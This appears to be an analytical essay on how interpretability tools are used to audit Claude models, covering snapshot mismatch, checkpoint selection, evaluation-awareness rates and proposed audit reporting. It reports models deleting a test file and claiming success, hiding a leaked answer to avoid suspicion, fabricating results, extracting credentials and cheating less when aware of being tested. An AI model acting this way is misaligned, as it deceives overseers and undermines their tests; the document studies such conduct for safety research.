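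The warm start also affected how useful these descriptions were. When the researchers looked for broader misbehaviour in models fine-tuned on bad advice, the explanations usually opened with a label for the text's genre and format, in the style that NLAs learn during training, and mentioned the subject of the fine-tuning only in passing. An agent that read these explanations often mistook the labels for the main finding. On a scale from 1 to 5, its reports averaged 2.67, compared with 1.80 for an agent that could only question the models and 3.55 for one using another method of comparing activations.

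Blasi Núñez and colleagues then trained two of the NLAs further on activation differences, with a bonus for naming the secret word, and tracked the results across tool checkpoints. On Qwen2.5-7B, most of the improvement came in the first pass through the data and lasted. On Gemma-3-12B, recovery of the word peaked between the first and second passes and then declined, so keeping the final checkpoint would have meant using a worse tool than an earlier one. At tokens before the user's prompt, recovery jumped up and down between checkpoints. Each average covered seven models and two seeds, so a change in one model under one seed could move it by 7 percentage points.

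They chose a checkpoint for each NLA using those seven models and tested it on seven others. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate of naming the secret word rose by 26.4 points on average across token positions. But words that suggest concealment, such as "secret" or "hint", became 9.0 points less common on average, and 56.4 points less common at the position with the largest drop. An auditor using the retrained NLA would be more likely to learn the word but less likely to learn that the model was hiding it.

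## Claude system cards that rely on tools fitted to earlier snapshots

Anthropic faces the problem of reusing interpretability tools whenever it audits one of its own models. It publishes the results in system cards, which report a developer's tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 7, 2026) has 32 pages on the model's internal state. For much of that analysis, the researchers used tools they had fitted before the model's training ended.

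### Tools and snapshots in the Mythos Preview audit

Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, using one snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The audit's NLA verbalizer started as an earlier version of Mythos Preview. The researchers also computed directions for emotions and personality traits by contrasting activations, a method similar to fitting a mean-difference probe.

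These tools were applied to several early versions of the model, and Anthropic warns that the behaviours in that section of the system card "may not be fully representative of the behavior of the final version". Results elsewhere in the card come from the final snapshot unless Anthropic notes otherwise.

A single finding can therefore involve three snapshots: one that supplied the SAE's training data, one that became the verbalizer, and one that produced the activations under study. Anthropic doesn't identify any of them by date or training step. Its description of the tools also omits the SAE's width, seed and fraction of variance explained, and doesn't specify which checkpoint from the verbalizer's own training was used. Outside researchers can't use this information to estimate how well either tool fitted the activations.

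There are practical reasons to audit early versions. Findings can improve a model only if they arrive while it is still in training, and Anthropic fixed some training problems that its monitoring found. It also wanted some assurance before its own staff used the model widely. Staff got the first version on February 24, after a 24-hour alignment review and six weeks before the card appeared. Some problems were also easier to study in earlier versions. The researchers analysed destructive actions in a version where these were more pronounced, and they had to use earlier transcripts to study the model covering up its wrongdoing because they never observed this in the final version.

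A finding about a February snapshot is evidence about the April model only if the training in between did not substantially change the relevant behaviour or its causes.

### Monitoring a model that is still changing

Anthropic used the SAE to monitor post-training. An automated pipeline identified latents for a list of concepts, including deception, evaluation awareness and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended). The researchers periodically sampled transcripts and flagged any in which a latent's highest score was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters, and people reviewed the most concerning ones.

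In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria used to grade it. In another, the model had to delete some files, but a bug in the training environment left it without a deletion tool. It emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions more generally.

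Because the SAE stayed fixed, retraining drift couldn't affect the monitor. The monitor's threshold is a greater concern because, as with Shire and Kim's probes, a general shift in scores could change the number of flagged transcripts even if the model behaved no worse. Anthropic doesn't report whether it updated the calibration set during training.

A rising number of flags would therefore be poor evidence of a trend. But the researchers used the monitor to find transcripts for people to read, which requires much less accuracy. A false alarm wastes some of a reviewer's time, but the reviewer can tell from the transcript whether the model did something wrong.

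### Features whose effects changed during post-training

To study destructive actions, the researchers took internal coding sessions in which the model had, for example, deleted files nobody had asked it to delete. They cut each transcript just before the action and had the model continue from there many times while they steered it. Steering with vectors for positive emotions such as "peaceful" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Vectors for negative emotions, and for traits such as "cautious", had the opposite effect.

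The researchers steered with an "unsafe and risky code" SAE feature in a session where the model lacked the credentials for a task and tried to extract them from a running program's memory. Both subtracting and adding the feature reduced this behaviour. Subtracting it led the model to pursue the task by ordinary means without considering the memory search, while adding it led the model to flag the task as unsafe and refuse. In some other settings, adding a moderate amount of a similar feature increased misconduct, and only stronger steering led to refusal. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the transgressive act and its wrongness, and that the wrongness has more influence on the model's behaviour when steering is strong.

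The researchers then tried to explain how post-training had changed the model. They had the pretrained and final versions continue the same transcripts from just before a misaligned action. Cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour increased most, while deception and destructive actions decreased modestly. But the researchers struggled to trace these changes to particular features. The causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, and they found no clear correlation between a feature's effect on behaviour and the change in its activity. In some cases, searching the training data for a telltale phrase or command gave a better explanation.

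An auditor who confirms a feature by steering has confirmed it only for the snapshot she used. Suppose a latent for concealing mistakes has an average score of 1.0 in February, and each unit raises the rate of concealment by 4 percentage points. By April, its average score is 0.5, but each unit adds 8 points. If she tracked only the scores, she would report that this cause of concealment had halved, although it still contributed 4 percentage points.

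Anthropic doesn't establish why the effects changed. The model may have begun to use the concepts differently. Or the effects may have changed only because the directions representing the concepts shifted slightly, so that vectors from a single snapshot no longer matched them. The "unsafe and risky code" feature suggests a third possibility. If post-training lowered the strength at which steering triggers refusal, the same amount of steering could promote misconduct in an early snapshot and suppress it in a later one. To check whether a vector is out of date, a researcher could derive a new one for the same concept on each snapshot and compare their effects.

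### When the SAE and the verbalizer disagree

Anthropic often checks one tool against another. In one case, an early version of the model was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. Its search query was too broad and returned the answer. The model submitted that answer without disclosing the leak, and widened its confidence interval to avoid suspicion. No concerning features were active while it wrote the query, which suggests an accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating fired strongly, and the verbalizer's text included "I cannot undo seeing this information". The model had also written that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so Anthropic could confirm the deception without either tool, and the tools mainly added evidence that the broad query was accidental.

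In another episode, the tools disagreed about whether the model was thinking about a grader. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a different test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's text referred to a grader at about 10% of tokens and included a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". An SAE feature for knowingly breaking rules was active, but the researchers found no SAE evidence of grader awareness. Anthropic is inclined to trust the verbalizer and suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned the relevant feature.

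That may be right, since claims that recur across tokens are more often true. But recurrence is weaker evidence if the verbalizer has a general bias toward a topic, as the NLAs that kept mentioning "book" did. The system prompt also stated that most of the model's reward came from passing the tests, so the verbalizer may have picked up the idea of grading because the model had read about it, whether or not the model was considering it. Anthropic did not test whether the apparent grader awareness affected the model's output.

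An auditor with only the SAE would have reported no sign that the model was thinking about a grader. The case also shows a limit of cross-checking. If researchers attribute every missing feature to the SAE's limitations, the SAE can only support the verbalizer's claims. For the comparison to test those claims, researchers would need to know beforehand that the SAE has a working latent for the concept.

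### How often Mythos Preview recognised a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use, which would make the test results misleading. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies partly on alignment assessments to argue that the company's models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. It lists as a limitation that such evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

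For Mythos Preview, the researchers measured evaluation awareness in automated behavioural audits, in which an AI investigator puts the model into invented situations. They excluded transcripts that told the model it was in a test or otherwise mentioned evaluation. They applied the verbalizer at the token just before each of the model's replies and graded whether the verbalizer's text indicated awareness of a test. A separate grader looked for awareness in the replies themselves.

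Anthropic found no awareness in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and awareness in 7.6%, mostly without the model mentioning it. If the grader had counted all the ambiguous turns as awareness, the rate would have more than doubled to 17.0%.

The unit of counting matters even more. An investigation can contain several separate conversations, and 28.7% of these conversations showed unverbalized awareness in at least one turn. More than half of whole investigations did, although Anthropic notes that some end with a debriefing that discusses evaluation openly. A report that the model recognised it was being tested could therefore cite 8%, 29% or more than 50%, all from the same model and verbalizer.

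As a control, the researchers applied the same method to 465 internal coding sessions. Only 7 of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) showed latent awareness, and the model mentioned a test in none of them. This suggests that the verbalizer doesn't report test awareness indiscriminately. But coding sessions are an easier control to pass than the audits, in which the model faces shutdown or discovers a crime. Anthropic acknowledges that spurious awareness could be more common in real high-stakes situations. High-stakes conversations with real users would be a better control, though they are harder to collect.

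The researchers also fitted a mean-difference probe to prompts that described a situation as a test and prompts that didn't. Anthropic calls the probe somewhat noisy, and its scores correlated only weakly with the verbalizer-based judgements. An auditor using only the probe would therefore have flagged a largely different set of turns.

The card includes four examples flagged by both methods, with probe scores in the top 5%. In one, a fictional darknet marketplace uses the model as its shopping assistant, and a user asks it to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refuses and discusses the real dangers of nuclear proliferation, while the verbalizer's text describes a "safety evaluation context". Anthropic has more confidence in these cases because both methods flagged them, but such examples don't validate the overall rate. Two unrelated methods that flagged 7.6% and 5% of turns would both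 flag about 38 turns in every 10,000 by chance.

To test how much this awareness affects behaviour, the researchers derived three vectors, one each for recognising a test, sensitivity to being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. They subtracted each vector from the model's activations during audits and used unrelated vectors as controls. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately. The largest effect was on cooperation with misuse, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. The steered model still showed misaligned behaviour less often than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6.

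This is reassuring evidence that awareness wasn't masking severe misconduct. However, Anthropic ran the experiment on an early version, with a slightly different set of scenarios from its main audits. Because the effects of features often changed during post-training, the result is weaker evidence about the released version.

### Rates for Opus 4.6

For Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their any-of-50-tokens rule. An automatic grader judged whether each explanation referred to a test and agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations.

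They applied the rule to seven alignment tests and nine capability tests. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. In ordinary coding sessions the rate was 4%, or 2 out of 50, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat 4% as an approximate noise floor. But with so few sessions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so a rate slightly above 5% may be no higher than in ordinary use.

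The rule can also miss test awareness. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, the NLA-based rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, so 50 random ones could easily miss the short passage where the model mentioned it. But even the explanations for tokens right beside that passage didn't mention a test, so sampling more tokens would not fully solve the problem.

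Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the rate as "a relative metric for comparing across evaluations or conditions". A rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believed it was in a test 20% of the time. Their experiments support using the rate for comparisons. On all six tests they tried, the rate rose when they added a direction for evaluation awareness to the activations and fell when they subtracted it. When Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on every test, though several differences were within the noise.

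All of these comparisons used one model and one NLA. If that NLA tended to miss awareness, it probably did so in both conditions, so the direction of the difference would still be informative. That reasoning does not apply to a comparison between two models, because each may need its own NLA.

### From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, which the model does not always verbalize. It also reports that grader awareness increased during training. If evaluation awareness also increases during training, an audit of an early snapshot will understate how aware the released model is of being evaluated.

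Anthropic reports significantly more verbalized awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in prior models. Researchers can make that comparison without interpreting activations, because verbalized awareness appears in the model's text. The comparison does not cover awareness that the model doesn't verbalize.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described a more automated method, already used for Opus 5. A Claude-based investigator reads a transcript with the help of an NLA and looks for places where the model's internal state differs from its written output. Claude then groups the findings into patterns, and people review them.

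In one pattern, the model recognised that a request was testing whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. In another, it fabricated results. In a session without any tool for running code, it wrote two strategies for a game and stated that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". The NLA's explanation at those tokens was that the model "never actually ran it in the session". The transcript alone shows that the result was invented, but the explanation suggests that the model knew this. Anthropic considers the patterns consistent with those in earlier models and does not consider any of them a sign of significant misalignment.

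All the activations in this analysis came from an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic ran the card's honesty tests on the final one. The analysis was meant to help establish whether the alignment assessment was reliable, so using an early snapshot makes it a weaker check on the released model. Behavioural monitoring had flagged the transcripts as concerning, so they are not a random sample. Anthropic doesn't use them to estimate a rate of awareness.

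For Mythos 5.2, in November, Anthropic did compare rates between models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the model's audit transcripts received an evaluation awareness score of 6 or higher, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge model gives it a score from 1 to 10. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the evidence is weak or the awareness isn't connected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or higher means the tools' output links the awareness to a concrete choice.

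These figures can't extend a trend that begins with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, because the measurements differ too much:

| Target model and text | Unit | Counts as aware if | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding sessions | Transcript | The explanation of any of 50 tokens refers to a test | 4% |
| Mythos Preview, coding sessions | Turn | The explanation just before the reply indicates awareness | 0.3% |
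| Mythos Preview, audits | Turn | The explanation or the reply indicates awareness | 7.6% |
| Mythos Preview, audits | Conversation | At least one turn shows unverbalized awareness | 28.7% |
| Mythos 5.2, audits | Transcript | The judge links awareness to a choice the model made | 43% |

Counting transcripts instead of turns could account for the whole increase from 7.6% to 43%. If each turn independently had a 7.6% chance of showing awareness, 42% of transcripts with seven turns would include at least one such turn. The new method also requires the awareness to be linked to a choice, which lowers the figure by excluding transcripts in which the model recognises a test but acts no differently. Nobody can tell how much of the difference comes from the model without scoring Mythos Preview by the new method.

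### Whether the rates are comparable between models

The four rates in the November comparison at least share a scale. But the same scale can give different results if the tools behind it differ in accuracy. Let $p$ be the true share of aware transcripts, $s$ the share of these that the method detects, and $f$ the share of the others that it flags by mistake. The reported rate is then

$$m = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

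Suppose two models are equally aware, and the NLA for the newer one detects more but also makes more mistakes:

| | True rate | Aware transcripts detected | False alarms among the rest | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 40% | 80% | 5% | 35% |
| Newer model | 40% | 95% | 8% | 43% |

These invented values reproduce the reported difference between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 without any change in awareness. The true difference could also be larger than the reported one if the newer model's NLA were less sensitive than the older model's. Nobody can measure $s$ directly, because a model's true belief about whether it is in a test isn't observable.

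The accuracy probably varies, because an NLA starts as a copy of its target model, and even separately trained models with the same architecture can represent the same information in different coordinates. An auditor therefore can't simply apply an NLA for an Opus model to a Mythos model. An auditor might reuse one NLA within a family, such as for Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as an upgrade to Opus 5. But a reused NLA can fit a fine-tuned model worst on text about the subject of the fine-tuning.

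Differences in the tool's training could also matter. Later NLA checkpoints are generally more informative, so an auditor who trained the newer model's NLA for longer might find more evaluation awareness for that reason alone. The count of reward-model terms in the altered Claude Haiku 3.5 rose and fell sharply between checkpoints of one NLA. Nobody has published how measured evaluation awareness varies across checkpoints, and a few points of variation would be enough to reverse the order of Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1.

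A result reported under a model's name may describe an earlier snapshot. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, contributed observations about AI research abilities to the Mythos 5.2 card. The observations date from September 23, almost seven weeks before the release, and concern a snapshot that METR calls "Model 3 Early" in another report. Grader awareness increased as Mythos 5 trained, so if two models' awareness rates came from different stages of training, that difference in stage could explain part of the gap between them.

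The judge adds another uncertainty, because a score of 6 or higher implies that awareness influenced what the model did, and text about the model's internal state can at most suggest such an influence. Steering against the awareness, as the researchers did with an early version of Mythos Preview, would test for it. In the post about Mythos 5.2, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour or in which direction, and that the card's wording and incomplete results leave the prevalence of awareness unclear.

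The comparison is therefore reasonable evidence that evaluation awareness is common in all four models. It is weaker evidence that Mythos 5.2 is the most aware. The one-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 is too small to interpret.

Behavioural tests can check the ranking without any NLA. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% and 53%. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards. The same is true of the 5.1 pair.

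This supports the finding that the newer model differs from its predecessor, and suggests a much larger difference than 43% against 35%. But the two results measure different things, because the NLA-based rate concerns tests that the model has to recognise for itself, while peralice told it outright. peralice also presents the results as very tentative, and tested only one change to the prompt, chosen as the most telling of those in an earlier post. Even so, the experiment partly supplies what cheema found missing, an estimate of how awareness changes behaviour. On this task, Fable 5.2 cheated about a fifth as often when it knew that someone was measuring it, so a test that it recognises could seriously understate how often it cheats in ordinary use.

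## What an audit would have to report

Anthropic increasingly relies on interpretability tools to explain misbehaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that its interpretability team now focuses on present-day safety work, including investigating why a model acted as it did. One reason is that written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. When a transcript contains less evidence, readers of an audit have to rely more on the tool. They can't judge its findings without knowing how the auditor chose it.

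### Errors that a reader should be able to catch

Suppose an auditor reports that a model has no feature for sabotage, but she trained and ran her SAE on a snapshot from two months before the release. Readers can catch this only if the report identifies the snapshot that supplied the SAE's training activations, the one the auditor examined, and the one the developer released. The report can identify each snapshot by its hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if even one weight changes. A developer can publish the hash without revealing anything useful about the weights. Two people can then confirm that they examined the same snapshot, and nobody can substitute another one later without being detected.

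Hashes show only whether two snapshots are identical, so the auditor should also report how far apart they are. She can report the number of training steps between them, but the tool's FVE on both snapshots is more informative, provided she measures it on text like that in the audit rather than neutral text. For a probe, the equivalent measure is its false-alarm rate on the released model.

An auditor might train ten dictionaries and show only the one that has a latent for deception. If she has to state how many seeds she ran and how many she shows, readers will see that she left out nine. The count should also include runs she discarded for technical reasons, along with those reasons. For example, the data release *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* excluded a whole group of SAEs because the activation threshold in their design received no gradient, so training never adjusted it. It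 lists the exclusion among its caveats, so readers can decide whether it was justified.

A stopping rule gives little protection if the auditor wrote it after seeing the results. She may have picked a neutral-looking rule, such as "stop at 300 million tokens", because an alarming latent disappears at that point. Readers therefore need to know the date she fixed the rule and the date she first saw a safety result. She can prove the order by giving her written plan to an outside reviewer before she sees any safety results.

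Even a rule fixed in advance can select an unusual checkpoint, such as the one at which the NLA for the altered Claude Haiku 3.5 suddenly mentioned reward models much more often. Results from checkpoints before and after the chosen one would reveal this. These checkpoints need to be far enough apart, because two saved within a few minutes of each other will nearly always give similar results. An NLA's FVE grows with the logarithm of training steps, so checkpoints at half and twice the chosen training length are sensible comparisons.

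The baseline an auditor needs depends on her claim. If she reports that a feature moved during fine-tuning, readers also need to know how much drift a null step produces. A convincing description of a latent means little unless she has run the same test on a model with random weights. The natural comparison for a rate of evaluation awareness is the rate in ordinary use, preferably in situations as dramatic as the tests. If removing a latent changed the model's behaviour, she should also report what happened when she removed random latents of similar magnitude.

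The layer, the training data and the threshold can each reverse a conclusion, so it helps to list the alternatives the auditor tried as well as the one she used. "Layer 30" could mean that she chose layer 30 in advance, or that she searched 48 layers and found the feature in one of them. With an NLA, the same applies to the number of tokens she sampled from each transcript.

### A sample statement

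The statement below is for an invented audit of a coding assistant. The auditors wanted to know whether the model internally represents that it is concealing a mistake when it reports on its work.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | In 24 of 400 coding sessions, a latent for concealing a mistake was active while the released model wrote its final report. |
| Target snapshots | The SAEs learned from the snapshot of 2 February (hash 4be197c0…). The sessions come from the released model, saved on 30 March (hash d2075a1e…) after 11,000 more steps of reinforcement learning. On the text of these sessions, FVE is 0.81 for the February snapshot and 0.78 for the released model. |
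| Tool and data | TopK SAE with 65,536 latents, 64 active per token, trained on web text and chat. The training data include none of the 400 sessions. |
| Layer | Layer 30 of 48, chosen in advance. An SAE at layer 20, trained with seed 1 only, had no latent that met the definition below. |
| Definition of the latent | It fires on at least 18 of 20 passages in which an assistant hides an error, and on at most 2 of 20 in which it admits one. |
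| Seeds | Five run and five shown. Seeds 1, 2, 3 and 5 flagged 24, 21, 27 and 19 sessions. Seed 4 had no latent that met the definition. The auditors named seed 1 as the main run before training. |
| Stopping rule | One billion tokens, fixed on 9 February. The auditors first scored a session on 2 April. |
| Neighbouring checkpoints | Seed 1 flagged 20 sessions at half a billion tokens and 25 at two billion. |
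| Threshold | The score that 10 of 1,000 honest sessions with the released model exceeded. |
| Baselines | 100 random latents, with thresholds set in the same way, flagged 5 sessions on average and 11 at most. An SAE trained on a version of the model with random weights had no latent that met the definition. |
| Effect on behaviour | Removing seed 1's latent lowered the number of sessions with an undisclosed error from 31 to 12. Removing a random latent of similar magnitude left it at 30. |

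Readers can use this information to adjust the headline figure. The threshold would flag about 4 of 400 honest sessions, so perhaps 20 of the 24 flags are genuine. The choice of checkpoint hardly matters here, but the choice of seed does, because an auditor with only the fourth dictionary would have reported that the model has no such feature. The result at layer 20 is a similar warning. The removal test supports the claim that the latent affects this model's behaviour, but the auditors ran it for only one seed.

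Researchers can already publish this much detail. The null-step release includes each run's settings and training logs, every number in the paper, and the code that produced those numbers. Readers can run a script and compare its output with a stored copy, and the researchers generated the numbers in the manuscript automatically. They did not save the intermediate SAEs from one experiment, but they recorded each one's drift, dead latents and selected epoch in tables. Readers can use these tables to recalculate retraining's share of the drift, before and after correcting for dead latents. A developer that wants to keep its tools private could likewise publish the tables without the weights.

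### Evidence from finding nothing

Many reassuring safety claims, including part of the argument in Anthropic's August risk report, rest on a failure to find a problem. Such a result is more reassuring the more often the method would have found the problem if it existed.

Let $p$ be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a certain feature, and let $d$ be the probability that a tool finds the feature if it is there. Assume that the tool never reports a feature that isn't there. After $n$ independent tools have found nothing, the probability that the feature exists is

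$$P(\text{feature}\mid n\text{ failures}) = \frac{p\,(1-d)^n}{p\,(1-d)^n + (1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $d = 0.3$, one failure lowers the probability to $0.35/(0.35+0.5)$, or 41%. The table shows what the initial 50% falls to at several detection rates.

| Detection rate | After one failure | After five independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 37% |
| 30% | 41% | 14% |
| 60% | 29% | 1% |
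| 90% | 9% | below 0.01% |

A single failure to find a feature at a 90% detection rate is stronger evidence that the feature is absent than five independent failures at 30%. An auditor who reports "no feature found" without the detection rate therefore omits the most important number for judging that result.

The 30% detection rate here is an assumption, unrelated to the 30% overlap that Paulo and Belrose found between two Llama dictionaries. Their figure describes whole dictionaries, not single features. The stability of an individual feature is closer to what the auditor needs, but researchers can estimate it only for features that at least one SAE has found. The detection rate also depends on whether the auditor recognises the latent. If half of all dictionaries contain it, and she would notice it among 65,000 other latents 60% of the time, the detection rate is 30%.

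To estimate how often an interpretability tool reveals a concept the model has learned, an auditor could train a known concept into a copy of the model and count how often the tool reveals it to other auditors who don't know what to look for. This estimate would probably be too high if the planted concept is more prominent than a naturally occurring one.

The calculation also assumes that the failures are independent, but five seeds trained on the same data at the same layer may all fail for the same reason. Suppose half of the features of this kind can't be found at the chosen layer with any seed, while the rest are found 60% of the time. The average detection rate is still 30%, so one failure still leaves a 41% probability that the feature exists. But all five seeds miss a real feature with probability $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4^5$, or 0.505, which leaves 34% instead of 14%. Adding more seeds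 can't bring that probability below 33%. The auditor would learn more from a second layer or a different kind of tool than from a sixth seed.

When an audit's detection rate is low, the conclusion depends mostly on the starting probability. If other evidence puts that probability at 10%, an audit that finds nothing lowers it only to about 7% if the detection rate is 30%, but to about 1% if the rate is 90%. Anthropic's risk report gives separate grounds for a low starting probability, including experience with earlier models and the training processes used for the current ones. For readers who find those grounds weak, an audit of unknown sensitivity is not a good reason for reassurance.

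METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 in March and mainly disagreed with it about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because evaluation awareness may weaken the assessment. A model that detects a test and behaves well lowers $d$.

### Choosing a checkpoint after seeing the result

Suppose a tool would flag 5% of a model's transcripts on average, and an auditor reads 50. The probability that she finds none is

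$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.077$$

or 7.7%. Now suppose she has ten tool checkpoints, applies each to its own 50 transcripts, and reports only the one with the fewest flags. If the ten results are independent, the probability that at least one checkpoint flags nothing is

$$1 - (1-0.077)^{10} \approx 0.55$$

So an auditor who can choose among ten checkpoints has a better than even chance of being able to report "0 of 50" without falsifying anything. She might sincerely believe that the other nine were overtrained.

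Choosing among checkpoints can also produce a false alarm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues estimated a noise floor of about 4% for their NLA. If a tool mistakenly flags ordinary transcripts at that rate, one checkpoint has about a 5% chance of flagging five or more of 50. With ten independent checkpoints, the chance that at least one does so is 39%. A researcher who picked that checkpoint could report a rate of at least 10% for a behaviour that never occurs.

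Checkpoints from a single training run aren't independent, because they start from the same weights and an auditor would probably apply them all to the same transcripts. The chance of an empty result would stay at 7.7% if ten checkpoints always agreed, and would be 21% if they varied as much as three independent ones. Nobody can tell how large the problem is in a given audit without results from several checkpoints, which is another reason to publish them.

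If the auditor publishes all ten counts, readers can see that they average 2.5 and that the zero is the lowest. She can also choose a checkpoint using one set of transcripts and report its result on another. The chance of finding no flags is then 7.7% again, because she didn't choose the checkpoint based on its result on the new transcripts. Even then, zero flags in 50 transcripts is weak evidence that the behaviour is rare, because the 95% upper limit on the rate of flags is 5.8%. Lowering that limit to 0.6% takes about 500 transcripts without a flag.

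### The cost of repeating the work

Running several seeds can take a lot of compute, particularly for NLAs. For Gemma-3-27B, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 GPUs each, which raised FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. That is 576 GPU-hours for one run, so five seeds would take 2,880, plus the supervised warm starts. They warn that the whole procedure may take too much compute and time for the largest models.

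An auditor could use less compute by training one warm start and running the reinforcement learning from it with several seeds. But the resulting NLAs would share any errors in the warm start, and those errors can persist through reinforcement learning, as they did in the NLA that began with false descriptions. Agreement between these runs would be evidence about the reinforcement learning, but much weaker evidence about whether the explanations are true.

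Comparing saved checkpoints takes far less compute than training, in which the verbalizer writes several explanations for every activation in every batch. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation it reads, so reading 50 tokens in each of 50 transcripts means generating 1.25 million tokens per checkpoint, or 3.75 million for three.

A transcript of 10,000 tokens would require 5 million tokens of explanation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of anything much longer. Audits often involve longer transcripts than that, so auditors will have to sample and report the sampling rule as part of the result.

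An auditor can refit a linear probe on many random subsets of her examples with little compute. Retraining an SAE takes more compute than refitting a probe but less than retraining an NLA, and the amount depends on the SAE's width and training length. Most items in the sample statement need no extra training for any tool, because the hash, dates, layer and threshold only record what the auditor did. An audit with a single NLA run can still be useful if she reports that she used only one seed and limits her claims accordingly. If she claims that something is present, an experiment on the target model may be a better use of her remaining budget than a second NLA.

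### Confidential details and outside review

A developer may object that some of these details are trade secrets. The dates and hashes should rarely be sensitive, but the layer count, the training data and the length of each training stage could help competitors. An outside reviewer could examine the confidential items and publish a conclusion. The value of that conclusion depends on what the reviewer is allowed to see and say.

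METR's review of part of Anthropic's August risk report shows the value and limits of this arrangement. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text.

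The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right to consider the risk low, though mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But reviewers who see only a written report, even an unredacted one, can't tell whether another seed or tool checkpoint would have given a different result unless the developer ran the comparison and included it.

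METR had more access for a later assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, but it could publish less of the evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions freely, while Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The stated aim of the redactions was to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted evidence. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

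An interpretability audit could use the same arrangement. If a developer won't reveal how many latents its SAE has, the reviewer can report that they saw the number and say whether the safety finding depends on it. Readers would still have to trust the reviewer's judgement, which is a drawback when the evidence is ambiguous. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

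Reviewers can guard against checkpoint selection even if the developer doesn't publish the tool. The developer would give them the hashes of all its saved tool checkpoints before anyone reads the test transcripts. The reviewers would then pick two or three at random, and the developer would run those and show them the results. This would prevent the developer from picking the most favourable checkpoint from those it had listed. It could still do extra training runs in secret and leave them off the list, so the reviewers would also need the training logs or some other record of the compute used.

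### Reading neurons directly

Some of these problems disappear if the auditor doesn't train a tool. Researchers had largely given up on reading individual neurons because a single neuron often responds to unrelated kinds of text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reconsider individual neurons by looking at what each one contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. Whenever an MLP neuron fires, it adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to the activation.

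In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, neuron 2,760 in layer 28 is involved in two apparently unrelated facts, the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the authorship of the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron adds "John" to the output. An automatic description of the text that activates it doesn't mention the name. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts seem to be spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represent related concepts.

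Audit findings about neurons are easier to check than findings about SAE latents because neurons are part of the target model. Anyone with the same snapshot can examine neuron 2,760 in layer 28. Neuron numbering also stays the same when a developer fine-tunes a model without changing its architecture, so an auditor can compare a neuron before and after fine-tuning without matching dictionaries or subtracting retraining drift.

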